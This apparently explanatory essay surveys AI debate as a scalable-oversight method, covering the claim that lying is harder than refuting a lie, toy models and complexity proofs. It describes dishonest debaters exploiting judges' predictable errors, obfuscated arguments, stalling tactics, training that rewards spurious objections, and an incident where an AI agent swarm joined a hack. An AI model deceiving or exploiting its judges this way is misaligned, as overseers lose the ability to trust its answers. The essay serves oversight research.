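# Is truth easier to defend than falsehood, and can AI oversight by debate rely on it?

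## AI debate and the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more or can do more than the people responsible for them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge picks the winner. The judge, a person or a weaker AI model, could not have answered the question reliably alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), when all three worked at OpenAI. The method depends on the assumption that when two equally skilled sides argue, the side with the correct answer tends to win.

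### Supervising work that people cannot check

AI systems learn much of their behaviour from human feedback. In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and training pushes the first model toward outputs that the second predicts will score well. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, point out that if the people scoring cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the model will learn to sound truthful whether or not it is.

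Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much a person can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph. Other tasks are too hard to perform but easy to judge. Few people could steer an unfamiliar robot body through a backflip, for example, but most can see whether the robot did one. In a third group of tasks, a person can do neither, because the answer may contain a flaw too subtle to notice. Developers could train a system to point out such flaws, but a reported flaw may itself be bogus, so something has to check the report as well, and so on. In a debate, these challenges continue until the remaining disagreement is small enough for a person to settle.

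By 2026 this difficulty had arisen in practice. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face incident, a hack in which a swarm of AI agents took part. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents left behind about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and about 1.2 million file fragments. METR's small team spent roughly $400,000 on using AI to help read this material, and at the end was still unsure whether the AI's account of the agents was true.

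Scalable oversight is the general problem of how to use AI systems to help people supervise those same systems accurately. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a theoretical paper from October 2026, still counts debate among the primary approaches to it.

### The debate game

In its simplest form the game has five parts:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
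3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (the game is "zero-sum"), so each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge works from instructions in ordinary language. Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The judge has no answer key, so in practice a debater wins by convincing the judge that it has done this.

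"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a traveller who wants to know where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick Bob. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which makes Alaska look right. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. A judge who felt sure and stopped before that reply would have sent the traveller to Alaska for a bad reason. The debate therefore ends when one debater resigns, seeing nothing more to say that would change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels confident.

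The debaters leave out most of the relevant considerations, such as Bali's beaches. Alice also cannot switch to Hawaii, because Bob has already beaten the answer she gave. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe another way the same debate might have gone, which Alice also loses. She objects that Bali is too hot, and Bob replies that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold. She then says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Bob points out that it is January. All the possible debates about the holiday form a huge branching tree, and a single debate follows one path through it. If Alice is good at picking her strongest line and still loses, that is evidence that she would have lost on the other paths. Similarly, an amateur who watches two professionals play one game of Go can count the score at the end and form a fair idea of who is stronger, without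 understanding the moves.

One path can stand in for the whole tree only if a debater can win by exposing a single flaw. A debater may therefore ignore nine arguments and win by refuting the tenth, whereas in competitive debating, leaving an opponent's point unanswered loses marks. Irving and colleagues concede that judges may find this rule unnatural, and that someone who has heard one moving argument and one misleading argument from the same debater may still believe the moving one.

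In this game, both debaters may choose the true answer, and the hope is that they will. Experimenters usually assign the answers instead, giving the correct one to one side, called the honest debater, and an incorrect one to the other, called the dishonest debater. These labels refer to the assigned side, not to what the debater believes. The reasoning is that if the honest debater can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a system that learns to play well will end up honest. Experimenters also tend to show the debaters a text or picture that the judge cannot see. This information gap stands in for the superior reasoning of some future system.

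Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a comparison to show what the second debater contributes. The experimenters assign a single adviser, the consultant, one answer to argue for, and it is correct only half the time. The judge can ask questions but never hears an opponent. They meant it as a worst-case version of RLHF, and it is harsher than reality in at least one respect, since an actual model may well be right more than half the time. But *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, which is how most people use these systems, is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

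### Debate as a training signal

AI debates are meant to take place mostly during training, not each time someone asks a question. Two copies of one model argue, the judge's verdict serves as the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the winning arguments more likely. This is self-play, the approach used to train the Go program AlphaGo Zero. The model's opponent improves as fast as it does, so the two sides stay evenly matched. This matters because a debater much stronger than its opponent might tell lies that the opponent cannot refute.

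After training, the game can stop at the second step, when the model has answered the user's question, with no debate. If bad opening answers lost debates during training, the model should have learned to open with good ones. OpenAI's 2018 post *AI safety via debate*, which announced the paper of the same title, calls debate "a way to get a training signal for complex goals" and says it does not guarantee that those goals will hold up in unfamiliar conditions. A developer could still run a debate over an important answer, but the scheme doesn't require it. People don't have to judge every training debate either. Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates.

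The assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie matters more in training than in a courtroom. When the dishonest side wins too often in court, the result is some bad verdicts, but in training each bad verdict also teaches the model to repeat the lies that worked. Irving and colleagues discuss one of their worries under the heading "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" They answer that systems under ordinary reinforcement learning can already learn to fool whatever hands out the reward. This is true, but it only shows that debate is no worse than ordinary reinforcement learning. If debate is safer, it must be because of the opponent.

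Arguments about debate usually concern its Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, both players choose at random with equal odds. Good training should bring the debaters near an equilibrium, so it matters whether debaters at equilibrium tell the truth or mislead the judge in some way that no opponent can punish. Real training only gets close to equilibrium, and Irving and colleagues admit that their hope for debaters who are merely close is "far from a solid argument".

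### The central claim

"AI safety via debate" says the usefulness of debate depends on one claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

An informal game played at OpenAI, which the honest player usually won, shows why someone might believe that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Two players can see a picture of a cat, and the judge cannot. The honest player marks a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. The liar, who has to claim that the animal is a dog, cannot admit that there is an eye there, so he calls it a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and there is none. The liar now needs a second lie that fits both the first and everything around it, while the honest player only has to keep describing the picture. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel,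 which the rules allow the honest player to reveal to the judge.

*AI safety via debate* (2018) states that "whether this claim is true for any particular setting is empirical" and notes that a reader could accept debate for questions about cats and dogs while doubting it for complex moral questions. It supports the claim with a theorem about perfect debaters before a judge who makes no mistakes, and with a small experiment in which an image classifier judged debates over handwritten digits. It also lists several reasons the claim might fail with human judges, the first being that a judge may already believe something false and refuse to give it up. Six months later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) described the assumption as telling the truth being easier than lying, and raised the question of whether it holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check.

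Irving and colleagues hoped that, if the claim holds, both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible at every equilibrium, each searching for details the other had missed. They also hoped that self-play would find an approximate equilibrium and stay near it, and that the resulting systems would be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures.

These are extra hopes, and they could fail even if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Two debaters might both become honest and forget how to refute lies because they no longer encounter any. The first to lie again would then win. The hope about capability matters commercially, because developers are less likely to use debate if it produces noticeably weaker systems. It could do so because arguing well may take up capacity that a model could otherwise use to find the answer.

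Other methods rely on a similar asymmetry. Some developers train critics, which are models that write criticisms of another model's work for a human evaluator. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) justifies them on the ground that verifying a bug in code is easier than finding one. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), a "helpful" prover writes convincing correct solutions, a "sneaky" prover writes convincing wrong ones, and a verifier has to learn to tell them apart.

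### Irving and Askell's call for experiments with people

In 2019 no AI system could hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so nobody could test the claim directly. Rather than wait, Irving and Askell proposed having people play the AI roles, with two human debaters and one human judge. Such an experiment involves no machine learning, and they thought machine learning researchers were the wrong people to run it. They appealed to psychologists, economists, political scientists and others practiced in designing careful studies of human reasoning. OpenAI said in the accompanying announcement, *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), that it was hiring social scientists to do this work full time.

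The experiments were meant to answer the question "For a given task and judge, is the winning debate strategy honest?" Because the question is about the strategy that wins, it can't be settled by testing unpractised liars. Honest people may easily beat them, but that would reveal little about AI debaters, which would get much more practice at lying if lying helped them win. So experimenters have to train their debaters, let them compete, and keep the winners. Even then, they might have missed a better liar.

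Finding suitable tasks is hard too. The experimenters must know the correct answer without the judge knowing it, and the incorrect answer must be plausible. The judge needs at least a few facts to check, because two debaters can argue forever about a coin toss that the judge never sees. The liar also must not give himself away in a way that only a human would. The picture game fails this last requirement, because a judge can ask each player to name as many details of the image as possible in fifteen seconds, and a human liar can't invent details that fast. An AI system might be able to. Irving and Askell were therefore right to be wary of reading much into the honest player's record in that game.

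They were just as unsure about the judge. They guessed that debate amplifies a judge's strengths or weaknesses, depending on the judge's ability. Above some threshold, debate would correct the judge's biases and extend what the judge could evaluate. Below it, a debater's best strategy would be to exploit those biases. They called this model "only intuition" and did not know whether people are above the threshold. But they thought selecting and training judges might help, as in Philip Tetlock's forecasting research, which identified amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals.

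They also tried a few debates, with experts in theoretical computer science as debaters and laypeople as judges. In one, even the layperson who had been in the room throughout picked the liar, having misunderstood the question. In a later debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve a certain class of logic problems, they let a judge interrupt with questions, and every judge, including several who only read the transcript, identified the honest debater. A couple of informal trials cannot establish how often truth wins, but the first shows that an honest debater can lose because of a misunderstanding that would have been easy to correct had they known about it.

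## What it means for truth to be easier to defend

An honest debater can lose because the judge misunderstands the question, as in Irving and Askell's trial, but also for other reasons. The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie doesn't distinguish among these reasons. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, note that when two sides argue over the solution to a system of equations, the most convincing answer is always the most accurate one. But when they argue over where to have dinner, or which of two immigration policies does more good, a misleading argument may let a compelling lie win.

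### Four claims in one

For the true side to have an advantage that training can use, four things have to hold:

1. There is a sound case for the true answer, or at least a flaw in every case against it that someone could explain to the judge.
2. If such a case or flaw exists, a debater with limited time and computing power can find it.
3. If a debater presents it, the judge recognises it as sound, and is harder to convince with a fake.
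4. If the judge would recognise it, training rewards debaters for using it.

For short, these are the existence, discovery, recognition and reward claims. Any one of them can fail while the other three hold.

Sometimes the honest debater has no argument that a liar can't match. One example is a hidden coin toss, which Irving and colleagues consider impossible to debate usefully. Even if both debaters know the coin landed heads and the judge is fully alert, the liar can say for tails anything the honest debater can say for heads. In other cases, a sound argument exists but is too long for the debate. Kovařík and Carey study a simplified game called feature debate, in which the world is a list of features, each debater reveals one feature per round, and the judge updates on them without error. They prove that a debate of N rounds gives the true answer if the answer depends on N features or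 fewer, because the honest debater can reveal all of them alone.

The honest debater can lose if the answer depends on even one more feature than they can reveal. Suppose four fair coins lie under four cups, the question is whether the number of heads is odd, and the debate lasts three rounds. The honest debater lifts three cups, while the opponent reveals only irrelevant facts. Seeing three coins doesn't help the judge work out whether the total is odd, so the judge still considers odd and even equally likely. In feature debate, the answer closest to the judge's final belief wins, so a debater who answered "fifty-fifty" beats one who told the truth, even though the judge made no mistake.

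In one example of a failure of discovery, the dishonest debater falsely claims that a number several thousand digits long has no factor ending in 7. A judge given such a factor could check it with a single division on a computer. But if the number is the product of two enormous primes, the honest debater has no known way to find the factor in a reasonable time. Obfuscated arguments are failures of the same kind. They are long arguments for false conclusions, and neither debater can locate the error with a reasonable amount of work.

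In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski describes a judge who would fail to recognize the better answer. The judge has to choose a short route for a travelling salesman, but approves any route that an AI system calls "democratic" or "peaceful" without checking the distances. Demski assumes that people can correct such errors once someone explains them well enough. If this judge could not, an honest debater could find the shortest route, state its length correctly and still lose to an opponent who called a longer route "peaceful".

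A scoring rule that looks harmless can make the reward claim fail. Demski quotes an example from Kovařík in which a debater notices a fatal flaw in the opponent's proposal, but the flaw is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% chance of confusing the judge. If a confused judge declares a draw, the debater does better to point out the flaw. If the developer instead makes both sides lose when the judge is confused, to discourage muddled debates, the debater does better to say nothing and leave the bad proposal unchallenged.

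These failures need different fixes. A longer debate would have solved the problem for the honest debater with the four coins, but it would not help the one whose judge likes the word "peaceful".

### Older versions of the idea

Many people have held that truth has a natural advantage in argument, though they had different parts of the idea in mind. In his treatise on persuasion, *Rhetoric*, Aristotle wrote that true and better things are by nature "practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in." "Easier to prove" covers both existence and discovery, since there must be a proof and the speaker must find it. "Easier to believe in" is about recognition. Aristotle supports this part by saying that people have a natural instinct for truth and usually arrive at it, and he blames the speakers when judges decide wrongly.

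Aristotle also made exceptions. He says some people cannot be taught, so even the most exact knowledge will not easily convince them, and a speaker has to argue from notions that everybody already shares. He approved of courts that banned irrelevant speaking, because he thought moving a judge to anger, envy or pity was like warping a carpenter's rule before using it. He thought this danger was smaller in a political assembly than in a court, because assembly members are deciding about their own vital interests and guard against irrelevance themselves, while jurors are deciding about somebody else's. A person hired to judge AI debates all day seems closer to the juror.

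Milton, in *Areopagitica*, his 1644 pamphlet against the licensing of books, asked "who ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter?" He took existence and discovery for granted, and his claim was mainly about recognition, that the public will come to accept the truth once somebody has stated it publicly. But he conceded that truth, when it first appears, looks "more unsightly and unplausible than many errors", which is why he expected censors to ban it. The open encounter therefore has to last long enough for people to get past their first impressions. Printed controversies can run for decades, but an AI debate stops after a fixed number of statements.

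Two centuries later, John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* that the saying that truth always triumphs over persecution is one of the "pleasant falsehoods" people repeat. He was not quite contradicting Milton, because he was writing about prison and the stake, while Milton was writing about a free encounter. Mill points out that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther and that the authorities put it down each time. The real advantage he allows to truth is that, over the ages, people will generally rediscover a suppressed true opinion until it reappears at a time when it can survive. This is a discovery claim, and a weak one for AI debate, because the rediscovery could take any length of time.

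Mill was more pessimistic than Aristotle about people's ability to recognize truth. He thought that ninety-nine people in a hundred cannot judge a matter that is not self-evident, but that they can correct their mistakes. He argued that wrong opinions "gradually yield to fact and argument", but only if someone presents the facts and arguments, and that few facts are clear without explanation. The hope behind AI debate is similar, with the debaters supplying both the facts and the explanation.

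The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), calls logical debate an "asymmetric weapon", meaning one that serves the good guys better than the bad guys. He calls violence, rhetoric and documentaries symmetric because they work equally well for both. For example, health authorities can make a moving film about a smoker with lung cancer, but tobacco companies can make an equally moving film about a man whose cancer came from asbestos, so over time each side should win about half the contests. Alexander argues that debate favors the good guys because, in ideal conditions, they have stronger evidence to present to people who are charitable, intelligent and wise.

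Alexander doubts that these ideal conditions ever occur. Even his minimum conditions for a productive debate include mutual respect, no cheering audience, and two people who are looking for the truth together and might change their minds. AI debate deliberately drops the last condition, since each debater only tries to win. His argument therefore supports AI debate less than the phrase "asymmetric weapon" suggests. The wiki entry *asymmetric weapons* also records Davis Kingsley's warning that some strategies work better for the bad guys.

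In 2013 Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer, remarked that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, recounts that he had just read Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* when he watched two public figures attack each other on a political talk show. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Jeff Yates, a journalist at Radio-Canada, spent three days checking a video that he estimated had taken fifteen minutes to make, because he had to verify every claim in it.

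Brandolini's remark is about the effort of finding a refutation, and debate can still work if he is right. A refutation that takes ten times as much work as the lie still wins if the honest debater can do that work. The single-flaw rule also helps, because it would have let Yates, as a debater, pick the silliest claim in the video and ignore the rest. In mathematics, one wrong line invalidates a long proof. But the rule doesn't help when the lie is a single claim that takes years of research to refute. Self-play makes this problem worse in one respect, because the debaters are evenly matched and the honest one has no extra resources for the harder task.

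### Demski's assumption that bad arguments have explainable flaws

Demski's essay states the existence claim explicitly. It begins with the "no indescribable hellworld" hypothesis from Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI safety, which says that if an option is terrible by human standards, there is always some way to explain why to a human. Demski calls such an explanation a defeater. But a system trained to produce defeaters might learn to argue persuasively against anything, including good options. So Demski also assumes that defeaters have defeaters, meaning that if an argument at any stage of the debate is bad, someone could explain what is wrong with it.

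The support for this is a rhetorical question, roughly what it would mean for an argument to be indescribably bad. The question is somewhat persuasive for matters of value, because if nobody could ever make a person see why an outcome violates her values, it is reasonable to wonder whether it does violate them. It is much less persuasive for matters of fact, because the hidden coin landed heads or tails whether or not anyone can show it to the judge. Demski says only that Armstrong's hypothesis is not clearly true or false.

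Even if every bad argument has a defeater, good arguments may have fake defeaters, which are objections that are wrong but convince the judge at first. Under Demski's proposed scoring rule, these can make it better to concede to a lie than to answer it. The judge assesses each statement in turn. A debater gains 1 point for apparently refuting the previous statement, and the debater who made that statement loses 2. After an opponent lies, a debater can end the exchange by conceding. Answering the lie works with probability p, and the opponent then appears to refute the answer with a fake defeater with probability q. Answering therefore earns p − 2q points on average, which is better than conceding only if p is more than twice q.

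Demski concludes that lying needs to be more than twice as hard as telling the truth. Since some lies are easier than others, a general guarantee would need the easiest lie to be twice as hard to make convincing as the hardest true refutation. This is a much stronger condition than Irving and colleagues' "harder". The factor of two comes from Demski's scoring rule, but the point about easy lies and hard refutations applies to any version of debate, because a debater who wants to win can choose which lie to tell.

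In the comments, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, distinguished the assumption that a defeater exists from the assumption that debaters can find it. He also described the worst case, in which every argument, honest or not, has some reply that convinces the judge. Nothing in the game then distinguishes honesty from dishonesty, so no way of turning the judge's verdicts into points can make honesty the only stable strategy, and the win may go to whoever speaks last.

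Demski agreed, and suspected that a clever enough adversary could find a convincing reply to every claim. The remaining hope was that honest defeaters are much easier to find than fake ones. This is a considerably weaker position, because the argument was originally about which defeaters exist and now depends on which ones debaters can find with the resources they have.

### A toy model

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how the claims combine. A critic attacks a claim, and the judge either rejects the claim or lets it stand. If the claim is false, the critic finds a real flaw with probability f. The judge accepts a real flaw with probability r and a spurious objection with probability s. The probability f covers both existence and discovery. If 60% of false claims have an explainable flaw and critics find half of those flaws, f is 0.3. The gap between r and s measures recognition.

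Suppose that critics who find no real flaw make a spurious objection instead. If critics find a real flaw in a false claim with probability f, and the judge accepts real flaws with probability r and spurious ones with probability s, then the judge rejects a false claim with probability fr + (1 − f)s. A true claim has no real flaw, so the judge rejects it with probability s. The truth advantage in this model is the difference, f(r − s). It can be small, but it is never negative as long as the judge accepts real flaws more readily than spurious ones.

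Now suppose that honest critics refuse to use spurious objections. The critic of a false claim is on the honest side, so when this critic finds nothing, the claim survives. Critics of true claims go on making things up. The truth advantage becomes fr − s, which can be negative. With r = 0.8 and s = 0.3, the results are:

| Chance of finding a real flaw (f) | Honest critics who find nothing | False claims that fall | True claims that fall | Truth advantage |
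|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | make a spurious objection | 75% | 30% | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | make a spurious objection | 40% | 30% | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | stay silent | 72% | 30% | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | stay silent | 16% | 30% | −0.14 |

Being scrupulous barely hurts the honest critic when flaws are easy to find, but it makes the critic do worse than the unscrupulous side when flaws are hard to find. With these values of r and s, that happens whenever f is below 0.375.

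Even a critic that starts with scruples will learn to object to everything if it is rewarded only for winning, because a spurious objection wins 30% of the time and silence never wins. That restores the advantage of 0.10. But with 100 false claims, 100 true ones and f at 0.2, the critic wins 70 times, and 54 of those wins come from spurious objections. With f at 0.9, it wins 105 times, and 33 of those wins come from spurious objections. So when real flaws are hard to find, most of the reward goes to bad arguments, which should worry a developer even though the critic still defeats false claims more often than true ones.

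Practice may also change s. If critics get better at inventing objections until the judge accepts fake flaws as often as real ones, r − s is zero and the truth advantage disappears however large f is. Tyre and Wentworth object to debate on the grounds that a judge's errors are predictable and debaters will learn to exploit them. In these terms, they predict that s will rise.

The model leaves out the defender's reply. A good defender of a true claim can show that an objection is spurious, which lowers s, and a good defender of a false claim can explain away a real flaw, which lowers r. Replies make truth easier to defend if they lower s more than r.

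### An average edge and a reliable verdict

Even with the best advantage in the table, 0.45, debate would be a poor safety test, because a quarter of false claims survive. If half of all claims are true initially, about 26% of the surviving claims are false. With an advantage of 0.10, the figure is 46%, only slightly below the 50% expected without a debate.

Kovařík and Carey's definitions draw the same distinction. They measure a debate's error by how far the winning answer is from the truth. For a yes-or-no question, the error can be 0 if the answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. A debate is "truth promoting in expectation" if its average error stays within some margin whenever the debaters play optimally. It is truth promoting in the worst case only if the error stays within that margin in every situation and for every outcome that optimal play could produce. A debate that gives the wrong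 answer in one situation out of a thousand has an average error of 0.001 and a worst-case error of 1.

Kovařík and Carey use the worst case by default, which is the better starting point for oversight. Correct results in debates about 999 harmless programs do little to reassure someone who needs to know whether another program contains a hidden back door. Training also makes the exceptions matter more than their number suggests, because a debater that gains by lying in one kind of situation has an incentive to steer toward it.

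Alexander makes a much weaker claim. He calls truth "a weak signal" and describes its side as winning only slightly more often than chance at first, but prevailing eventually. He notes that changing the minds of 2% of people would have flipped three of the previous four US presidential elections. A small advantage matters a lot in politics because the argument goes on for years among millions of people. Alexander compares them to observers scattered through a hurricane, who can average their readings because the stray gusts cancel out. But a single judge with a fixed blind spot will make the same mistake every time the same argument comes up, and averaging those verdicts will not remove it.

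## Proofs that honesty wins before an ideal judge

In most mathematical work on debate, researchers replace the human judge with a simple computer program that never errs on the small question left at the end. They then work out which problems two debaters could settle in front of it. The program can be far weaker than the debaters and still pick the right side every time.

### From a judge working alone to a full debate

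Irving and colleagues let the debaters compute anything they like, but their judge has to run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Doubling the length might make such a program take eight times as long, but it roughly squares the running time of a program that tries every combination of possibilities.

Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them. A polynomial-time judge with no help can answer the questions in the class P, such as whether a given number is prime. The judge could not try every order in which a van might visit fifty addresses, but if a debater, Alice, claims that some route is shorter than 200 kilometres, she can show the judge that route and the judge can add up the distances. The class NP consists of questions like this one, where a "yes" answer has a proof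 that the judge can check quickly.

If a second debater, Bob, may reply, Alice needs a statement that survives every possible reply. A chess puzzle that asks for mate in two has the same layered form, because White needs a first move that allows mate on the second, whatever Black does in between. Each further statement in the debate adds a layer. If the number of statements can grow with the length of the question, but no faster than a fixed power of that length, debate can solve every problem in the class PSPACE. This class contains all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

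| Statements before the judge decides | The answer is "yes" when | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | the judge's own check succeeds | P |
| One | Alice has a statement that passes the check | NP |
| Two | Alice has a statement that passes whatever Bob replies | Σ₂P |
| A number that grows with the question | Alice has a good answer to every reply, all the way down | PSPACE |

Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, a designer can choose a polynomial-time judge such that two perfect debaters, making polynomially many statements, always produce the right answer. The proof takes only a few lines because a textbook theorem shows that every PSPACE problem can be put into the form in the last row of the table. In that form, the debater defending the true answer, Alice for "yes" and Bob for "no", can win whatever the other says.

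This guarantee covers every question in the class, so it meets the worst-case standard that Kovařík and Carey use by default. That standard has been harder to meet in protocols for debaters with limited computing power. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, an earlier protocol of this kind secures honesty on all but a small fraction of questions, while the paper's own protocol makes honesty the best policy on every question.

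The theorem guarantees only that a suitable judge exists for each problem, so a sensible judge may not be enough. The designer has to write rules that force the debate into the right form, and a person told only to reward "the most useful true thing" has no such rules.

One problem in PSPACE is predicting the state of a physical system after an astronomically long time, provided that its state at any moment has a short description. Alice states what the system will look like at the end and at the halfway point. Bob says which half contains a mistake, Alice describes the middle of that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. The method works only for deterministic systems, because if chance plays a part, there is no single correct midpoint for Alice to state.

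### A lie about a total

Counting works in the same way. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 16. The right answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to seven, so at least one of them is wrong. For example, she might correctly claim four below 8 but claim three from 8 to 15, where there are two.

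1. Bob points to the range from 8 to 15. Alice splits her three into one from 8 to 11, which is correct, and two from 12 to 15, which is false.
2. Bob points to the range from 12 to 15. Alice claims one prime in 12 and 13, which is correct, and one in 14 and 15, which is false.
3. Bob points to 14 and 15. Alice has to say which of them is prime, and picks 15.
4. Bob points to 15. The judge finds that it is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

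The judge has added a few small numbers and checked whether one number was prime. It now knows that Alice's answer was wrong, but not how many primes there are below 16. If she had said six, the correct count, she could have split the total truthfully each time, and whichever ranges Bob chose, the debate would have ended on a number she was right about.

Each split halves the range, so the debate stays short even when the count is enormous. A debate over the number of primes below 2¹⁰⁰, a range of about 10³⁰ numbers, takes 100 splits. The best counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, or about 10¹⁵.

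Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as "analogies only", since they don't expect any practical machine learning system to solve everything in PSPACE. The results give them hope that the models and the training, rather than the judge's feedback, would limit what debate can do. Of the four claims that make up the truth advantage, the theorem establishes existence for a huge class of questions, but it assumes discovery and recognition.

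### How much of a debate the judge has to read

A debate about a hard problem may be very long, and people's time is scarce. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts how much the judge reads, which the 2018 theorem does not. Its "debate query complexity" is the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) that a judge must read, from the debate and the original input together, to be certain of picking the right side. This measure excludes the length of the debate and the debaters' work.

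The number is small because the judge checks at most one step of the calculation. A calculation can be represented as a circuit, a network of gates that each take in two bits and put out one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts them all or gives the number of one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, a technique known as cross-examination. The judge reads Bob's number and three of the bits Alice wrote, the gate's output and its two inputs. Naming one gate out of s takes log₂ s bits, so the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits. For a circuit of about a million gates, that comes to 23.

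No debate can do much better when every bit of the input matters. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each time where to look next, can look in at most 2ᵏ different places across all possible debates. If the judge could never read some bit of the input, flipping that bit could change the right answer without the judge noticing. So for an input of n bits, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, or about 20 when n is a million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that letting the judge look in random places and be wrong up to a third of the time lowers this bound by only three bits.

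Their main theorem applies the same trick to the judge. Alice writes out the judge's own calculation, Bob points to an error in it, and a new judge checks that one gate. A judge can therefore decide any problem in PSPACE by reading only some constant times log₂ n bits. The converse also holds, with a technical allowance for a hint that depends only on the length of the input. In their conclusion, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a million-bit input requires "only around 20 queries" however complex the problem, but this leaves out the constant. If the original judge's circuit had n³ gates, their bound would be 63 queries, which is still tiny compared with the 10¹⁸ gate values Alice would have to write down.

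It would also be hard to prove that some familiar problem requires the judge to read much more. A proof that the judge must read log₂ n + 6 bits for a problem in NP would show that the problem requires a circuit of at least 8n gates, a higher lower bound than anyone had proved for such a problem when the paper appeared.

These figures apply to calculations with a known layout, where any gate can be understood by itself. To judge a sentence from the middle of an argument, a person would usually have to read the definitions and earlier steps first. The judge can also skip the rest of the transcript only because Bob has checked all of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between language models behave anything like this, and whether the judge can still read so little when the debaters have limited computing power.

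### When debaters can only reveal one fact at a time

In feature debate, an honest debater with three rounds lost when the question was whether four coins under cups showed an odd number of heads. Under the splitting rules, the honest debater, Bob, can win on the same question. Alice says whether the number of heads is odd for all four coins and for each half. If she lies about the total, she must also lie about one of the halves. Bob points to that half, Alice says whether each coin in it is heads or tails, Bob points to the coin she got wrong, and the judge lifts that cup to check.

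A judge in feature debate can also verify one coin. But the debaters may only state the values of single coins, so neither can make a claim about a group of coins and then have to defend it. Kovařík and Carey leave such high-level claims out of their model for simplicity, though they write that these claims seem critical for the success of debate. The model is still useful for debates in which a judge has to form an overall view from separate facts.

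They judge a debate design by how accurate the most persuasive answer is. Each debater can foresee where the best arguments would lead, and opens with an answer those arguments will favour. A debate that sounds honest therefore scores badly if it ends in a wrong answer, while one full of tricks scores well if the tricks cancel out.

Kovařík and Carey suggest that a debate is probably not tracking the truth if reversing the order of speakers changes the result a lot, which is easy to test. Suppose the judge would end up 80% sure of a claim if its supporter spoke last, but only 40% sure if its opponent did. Every answer from 40% to 80% is then equally good for the debaters, and whatever the truth is, at least one of those answers is 20 points or more away from it.

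Some questions are unfair to one side from the start. Suppose the debate is about whether ten locks are all shut. Each is as likely to be open as shut, and all ten are shut. In a three-round debate, the honest debater can show the judge only three shut locks, while the opponent talks about something else. The judge correctly puts the chance that the other seven are shut at 1 in 128, and the opponent wins. If one lock had been open, the honest debater could have won by showing the judge that lock alone.

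A dishonest debater can also stall, using up the honest debater's time with facts that are true but misleading. For example, if it reveals a recall notice for the locks, the honest debater has to use a turn to show that the owner replaced the faulty parts. If each such fact takes several turns to explain, the debate can end before the honest debater gets to its own case.

Debate works better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, which is roughly true of the pros and cons of buying a particular car. Each fact then multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, whatever the judge has already heard. Both sides do best by revealing their strongest facts, the order of speaking makes no difference, and there is exactly one optimal answer.

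That answer can still be badly wrong in a short debate. Suppose the judge starts with even odds that a used car is sound. Ten mildly reassuring facts would each double the odds, and two alarming facts would each divide them by eight. Together, the twelve facts give odds of 2¹⁰ to 8², or 16 to 1, that the car is sound. In each round, the honest debater reveals one reassuring fact. The opponent reveals an alarming one, or something irrelevant once the alarming ones run out.

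| Rounds | Odds that the car is sound | Judge's belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 2 | 1 to 16 | 6% |
| 6 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 10 | 16 to 1 | 94% |

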